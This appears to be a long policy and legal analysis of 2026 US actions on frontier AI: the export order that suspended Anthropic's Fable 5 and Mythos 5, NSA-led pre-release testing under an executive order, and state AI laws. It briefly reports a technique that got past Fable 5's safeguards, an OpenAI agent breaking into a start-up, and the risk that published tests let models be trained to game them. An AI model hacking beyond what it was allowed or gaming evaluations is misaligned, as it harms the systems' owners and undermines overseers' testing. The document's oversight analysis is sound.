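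The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

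Lutnick's licence requirement did not formally apply to American users, but Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer in Ohio might be a student from Canada. Applying for a licence for each foreign user was unworkable for a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

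Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Talks continued at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday they had reached an impasse.

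Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions on it, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained blocked. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. It also reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

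He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. He also said, according to Fortune (2026), that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

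Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the product changes and promises the company had made by then. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant failures of its safeguards.

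These were public commitments by Anthropic, not terms of a licence, but the company had good reason to keep them because Lutnick could send another letter. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which of them would receive it.

### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute for controlling exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can act much faster by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement that takes effect at once.

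BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and a public rule often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented, because it barred every foreign national in the world from products that had been under no export restriction the day before.

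Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The 2018 Act allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The regulations also allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

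The rule on military intelligence fits the order poorly. It concerns a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's letter applied equally to a Danish schoolteacher and a Russian officer. He warned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he did not explain what it would use them for. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. The government could have answered that a determined intelligence service would use a front company in a friendly country, but Lutnick did not give that reason.

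The order relied on the idea of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent US residency, the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to India, even though nothing leaves the building. Lutnick applied the same idea to the use of a chatbot.

### The argument that access is not an export

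A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes users abroad as having access to a capability without possessing the technology behind it.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The bureau also concluded, in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export when the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website.

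Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the House considered the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to such use. This evidence is only suggestive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

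Another possible defence, mentioned in the Harvard Law Review essay, is an exception for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if people who use Fable 5 do not receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that Congress had designed these powers for publicly available AI systems. He also raised a possible First Amendment conflict, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

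### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, took a more favourable view. He thought the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic was legally dubious but that the export order rested on "at least a facially plausible" framework. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to work out which arguments the government might use.

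Model weights are the easiest part of his analysis, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only the few foreign employees with access to them. It could even have kept some of the researchers Anthropic needed from helping to repair the safeguards.

His argument about the model's answers goes much further. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explains how to build controlled software for cyberattacks, its answer may itself be controlled technology. The user receives that answer, so the argument doesn't depend on whether access to the model counts as a release. If Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop such answers, the government can defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution.

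On this theory, the legality of the order depends on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed. Sacks said the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the reported results were minor. In its later tests, less capable models from three companies found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found.

The government could also have cited distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities this way without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it would have had trouble dismissing the danger. But a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, would have weakened the government's argument. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though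 a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can ask whether the model gives adversaries anything they couldn't already get elsewhere, the test Anthropic relied on in its defence. Or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so an agency that waits for proof may act too late.

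The theory based on the models' answers is the strongest of these, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick gave. He imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. That fear could justify keeping the models from certain countries or blocking certain kinds of answer, but it hardly justifies stopping a French designer from using Fable 5 to improve a brochure. A court might have deferred to the government anyway, as the D.C. Circuit later did over the Pentagon's designation.

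### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under the president's emergency economic powers.

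Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Commerce could still send a similar letter, and its recipient would face the same uncertainty about whether access is an export.

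### Who made the decision

The Commerce Department is a civilian department, although BIS does security work. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that its mission is to protect critical technology and supply chains (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). His statement opened a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July, where members questioned him about the Anthropic letter.

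Kessler's answers, as reported by S&P Global (2026), indicate that Commerce made the decision itself. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off and that no interagency review took place. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within Commerce's standards institute. He would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call."

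The shortcut therefore left the Defense Department without a formal say. It might have gained one if Anthropic had applied for a licence, but Lutnick brought the models back by removing the licence requirement, first for some users and then for all.

Press reports describe a much larger White House role than Kessler's testimony does. Axios reported that Lutnick phoned Amodei "at the direction of President Trump". Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. The White House science office, the national cyber director and the Treasury's chief information officer took part in the technical talks, and agency heads approved the changes before the models returned.

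These accounts are partly compatible. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, and officials had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday afternoon, which left little time for a careful evaluation. Most likely, the president and his advisers decided to act, and Commerce provided the statutory authority and signed the letter.

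The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's classified networks, also had influence. It was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Security officials had already lost some trust in Anthropic. After the administration approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to the lab.

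During the June talks, the NSA and CAISI both judged Anthropic's first repairs insufficient, and the company had to do more. So the NSA wanted the controls and helped determine when they could end, but it could not have issued them.

The Pentagon's role is less clear. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, encouraging suspicions that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their earlier dispute. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that the order singled out one company because no other model had yet reached Mythos's level. None of these reports mentions the Pentagon having a role in the decision.

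### Why no exemption in an AI law mattered

The United States had no general federal law on commercial AI, so there was nothing to exempt Fable 5 from. The exemption for national security systems applies to the government's own AI, and Fable 5 was a consumer and business product. Abolishing every national security exemption in US AI policy the day before the order would have left Lutnick with the same powers and the same legal weaknesses.

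Officials acted because they thought the model was unusually dangerous, so strategic importance influenced the decision. But it did not trigger an exemption, and it was not by itself the legal test. Under the rule on military intelligence, Lutnick could act only if there was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach particular foreign users.

A civilian department acted under its own statute, with advice from a civilian testing centre, and no civilian regulator lost its authority. The NSA gained strong influence in the talks but no power to give Anthropic orders. Its expertise in hacking is enough to explain that influence, and nothing in the reports connects the influence to the agency's exemption from civilian AI rules.

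### Objections to governing by private letter

Anthropic objected to both the reason for the order and the way the government made it. It did not think that a narrow weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company warned that applying that standard to everyone would practically stop new releases, because no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

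The complaint about process is the more persuasive one. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in how people judged the weakness, and outsiders could not see all the evidence. But the process was plainly deficient, because Anthropic received no written explanation of the danger and no one could look up what a model must do to avoid the same treatment. The letter's one clear advantage was speed, which the Center for American Progress's proposal for temporary restrictions with judicial review would preserve.

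On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who in the administration would decide when access could return. They also asked on what basis Commerce could skip the interagency process and public notice that the 2018 Act provides for before the department identifies an emerging technology. That question concerned a legal weakness separate from the dispute over exports.

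Members of both parties raised the subject again at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before increasing its enforcement spending, which would rise from $122 million to $301 million under its budget request. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

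Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. That threat makes the procedure considerably less voluntary, and it rests on a reading of export law that no court has tested.

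A statute that expressly let the government shut down a dangerous model would remove that uncertainty, because officials would no longer have to describe a shutdown as an export control. In July, after an OpenAI agent broke into a technology start-up, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

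## US pre-release testing of frontier models and the role of the NSA

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relied on developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order followed alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. It let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decide how capable a model must be before the government asks to see it early.

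### The order's terms

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking and related work. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the final decision on that threshold. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials, but they cannot veto his decision.

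It is less clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. Under the order, developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a model they are building qualifies. Whoever runs the classified tests, most likely the NSA, will probably answer.

The threshold concerns cyber capabilities only. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as power companies that would use it to find their own security flaws. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes this as 30 days before publication, but under the order's wording the period can end earlier. If a developer planned to give electricity companies a model on 1 October and release it to the public on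 1 November, officials could start testing at the beginning of September, two months before the public launch. The government and the developer would choose the trusted partners together.

The order does not make release depend on the test result. If the NSA discovered on the last day that a model could break into bank networks, officials would have to persuade the developer to wait or find a power in another law to delay the release.

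Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3, and a later clause preserves the authority that other laws give each department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export law against Anthropic, so he did not breach this limit. The Center for American Progress calls the two actions a "stark contradiction", which is a fair description of the policy but not of the law.

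Trump could not have done much more by executive order alone, because an order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only when a statute authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

### How the agencies divide the work

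The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists the NSA as the lead agency for the order's benchmark and the Treasury as the lead for its voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury is an unusual choice for software testing, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, was already running the response to Mythos.

The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws. With help from the NSA, CISA and willing companies, it is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which ones to patch first. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse.

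CISA protects the networks of civilian agencies and can issue binding directives to those agencies. It must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems protect military and classified networks, so the order keeps the existing division between national security systems and other systems.

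The standards institute NIST has the smallest role. The three lead departments need only consult it, through the commerce secretary, although its testing centre, CAISI, had been examining unreleased models for some time. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Commerce announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons, which the NSA's benchmark leaves out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that technical expertise is concentrated at CAISI and thought the new process might build on its evaluations.

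### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version that included 90 days of government access in May. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. NOTUS reported that David Sacks had raised concerns about the effect on the industry. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also mentions companies' complaints of overregulation.

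Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a developer that spends a month on its own final tests anyway, since the government can run its tests at the same time. But a shorter review is less thorough, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it might be too short to identify some risks. It also warned that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

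In the spring, the White House's cyber office had worked on a stricter approach that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The June order does not include this requirement.

### A framework that only companies can read

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

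The next day, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with industry. More than ten companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report adds that the administration had put no single department or official in charge of AI oversight, and that Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead.

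The framework's contents are known through people who attended. Sources told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. One practical reason to exclude them is that the framework has little to offer a small developer that publishes its work for free. But a hacker would find an open model just as useful as a closed one. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to extend the reviews to open-weight models.

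The secrecy goes further than the NSA's tests require. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House chose to share it only with participating companies. Industry sources told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that some firms that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the framework.

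Objections came from both sides of American politics. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, quoted the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, calling the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public". The group argued that such a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria. By September a coalition from left and right was demanding that the government publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

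The legal group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework in early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

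### What companies have submitted, and what the government delayed

There is little public information about submissions. The government has not published a list of covered frontier models, and no developer appears to have announced that one of its models met the NSA's threshold. The best evidence concerns GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released while officials were still writing the framework.

OpenAI had shown the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities in advance. On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested this "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government therefore delayed a public release by at least about twelve days without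 issuing an order.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Yicai reported that officials approved the partners one by one, which would mean a much larger role for the government, but OpenAI's statement does not confirm this.

The other known case, also from June, is the export order against Anthropic's two models, which halted a release after it had already happened. Since the administration finished the framework, there has been no public sign that officials have used it to delay or block a model. Reviews may have gone smoothly, or companies and officials may be settling their differences in private. Outsiders cannot tell because the framework is unpublished.

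### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order gives no agency a new power over models.

The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check whether those controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the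 company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, a response to incidents at several of the companies, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

None of the accord's four layers gives the NSA or any other agency a role, whereas the June order has the government do the testing. The accord also covers more kinds of risk than the order, including biological and chemical ones.

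Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. He was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord's text leaves room for later legislation. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sacks was more satisfied, and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

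### Has a licensing system formed?

Two weeks after the accord, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, wrote in the legal journal Lawfare about a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

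Conner had set out the argument over the summer for the Center for American Progress. He wrote that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early, and when the public gets it. A company can in theory decline a request, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic in June. Conner admits that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. He worries about one person having unchecked control. A president could secretly let his own party's national committee have a new model before an election and keep it from the other party, or hold up a company while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead.

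Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk.

The evidence partly supports describing US pre-release testing as "de facto licensing." GPT-5.6 waited for official approval, and the head of Commerce's export-control bureau has told Congress that companies which ignore the order's procedure know what tools he has. A developer of a leading closed model would be reckless to release it without talking to the government first. But a licensing system normally requires everyone to apply, and this one leaves out open-weight models and has produced no known refusal. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly with a model that was good at hacking, and no public evidence shows that fear of Commerce was the deciding reason. The term fits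 how the government treated two companies in June, but outsiders cannot see the reviews that would show whether it also fits the autumn.

Critics of the order also disagree about the remedy. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has the right structure but should have been mandatory. A statute that made testing compulsory and let companies challenge the results in court could satisfy both.

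### Where Congress might put the authority

The bills before Congress mostly favour civilian departments. The AI Kill Switch Act of July would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. That department is civilian, though it includes border police and an intelligence office. The bill would allow the government to stop a model that testing has shown to be dangerous, which the June order does not.

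The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

An earlier Senate bill, proposed in September 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The department is civilian but maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so its laboratories already employ scientists with security clearances. It could handle classified tests without being an intelligence service. Hawley supported Trump's order but said he "would go farther".

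Neither these three bills nor September's American AI Security Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. All four will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. For now, the executive order remains the main federal arrangement for testing frontier models before release.

### An intelligence agency as examiner

The NSA's espionage and defensive work gives it a better idea than most of what a dangerous hacking tool looks like. It also has information that no civilian tester has. For example, it may know which flaws foreign intelligence services are currently exploiting, and can check whether a model finds them unaided. Publishing such tests would reveal the flaws and let developers train their models to do well or badly on the tests. This is a good reason to classify the test questions, but a weaker reason to classify the threshold, and it does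 not explain why the framework is unpublished. Both theframework and the threshold could be published without revealing the questions.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, complained on X that the NSA labels a model "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He wrote that a company can decline the programme but not the label. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Under the order, the label by itself imposes no duty, but it could still hurt a company if Commerce later cited it as grounds for an export restriction. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could challenge the restriction but would struggle to challenge the label itself.

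The NSA's own interests are a more serious problem. It needs undiscovered software flaws for espionage, so a model that finds thousands of them is valuable to it. The lower its director sets the threshold, the more unreleased models the agency may be able to examine. Under the order, access comes with protections on confidentiality and use, and the clearinghouse is supposed to get flaws patched. But the details of the protections are presumably in the framework, so the public does not know whether the NSA may use a developer's unreleased model in its own operations. US agencies already have a procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker, and it allows them to keep some flaws secret.

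The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would attract attackers. The NSA has lost control of sensitive material before. The WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in 2017, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the agency.

A better arrangement would be for the NSA to supply classified test material to a civilian tester with cleared staff, which would apply a published standard. CAISI is the obvious candidate. Its work alongside the NSA on Anthropic's repairs in June suggests that a civilian centre can do demanding tests of this kind. The NSA might hold back its most sensitive material, which would make the civilian tests somewhat less realistic, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a standard that companies can read and courts can apply.

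### What the NSA gained

Executive Order 14409 comes closer than any of the exemptions to making strategic importance a legal test, because its threshold depends on what a model can do, not on who uses it or why. But crossing the threshold does not exempt a model from any civilian law. The model's developer gets an offer of early testing, which developers of equally capable open-weight models apparently do not get.

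No civilian regulator lost authority, since no federal agency previously had general authority over frontier models. Commerce kept its export powers. NIST did lose standing, because the president's choice of lead agencies made the government's existing tester one of several bodies to consult.

The NSA gained authority over a decision and, where developers agree, access to their unreleased models. It still cannot demand a model or stop a release. These gains are the best support so far for the weak claim, although the mechanism is closer to Anton Leicht's point about classified knowledge than to an exemption. The NSA's role formally rests on a presidential order, which a later president could rescind.

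## How US state AI laws treat national security

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, so the binding US rules for their developers come mainly from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Colorado instead passed a law on automated decisions about people, but replaced it before it took effect.

### What California requires and lets companies withhold

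The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train a model. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

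California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. These are major national security concerns, and legislators assigned them to a civilian body, the state's Office of Emergency Services.

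A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to the confidential portal for these reports. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is up to $1 million.

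California's SB 53 mentions national security mainly as a reason for keeping information from the public. A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect US national security, public safety, trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The developer initially decides what to redact, without asking a security agency. The clause covers only published documents, so a developer cannot use it to hide an incident from California's Office of Emergency Services.

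Two other provisions protect the federal government. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. For example, a Pentagon contract to adapt a model for classified work might forbid the developer to tell anyone outside the department about the model's failures. The developer would not have to report those failures to California, but it would still have to report failures of its public model. A contract that did not mention reporting would leave the developer's reporting duties unchanged. The contract exception applies to contracts with any federal body, including the Department of Agriculture.

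### New York and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so companies can probably redact them on much the same grounds. New York's deadline for developers to report an incident is stricter, at 72 hours.

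The amendments also changed who receives the information. The earlier text required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and its attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Davis Polk notes that incident reports will now go to the Department of Financial Services. This department supervises banks and insurers, and has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's legislators therefore moved oversight of frontier AI away from the state's security body and towards a financial regulator.

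Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It exempted companies' work under, or in connection with, a contract with the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA. The exemption did not cover systems used for decisions about employment or housing. A contractor could have built software to allocate military health care without following the Act, but not software to screen the Pentagon's job applicants.

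This exception was a poor match for national security. It covered NASA contractors even if their work had no security purpose, but not CIA contractors. Nobody ever used it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that Colorado first postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law requires less of companies, mostly transparency and consumer rights, and is due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

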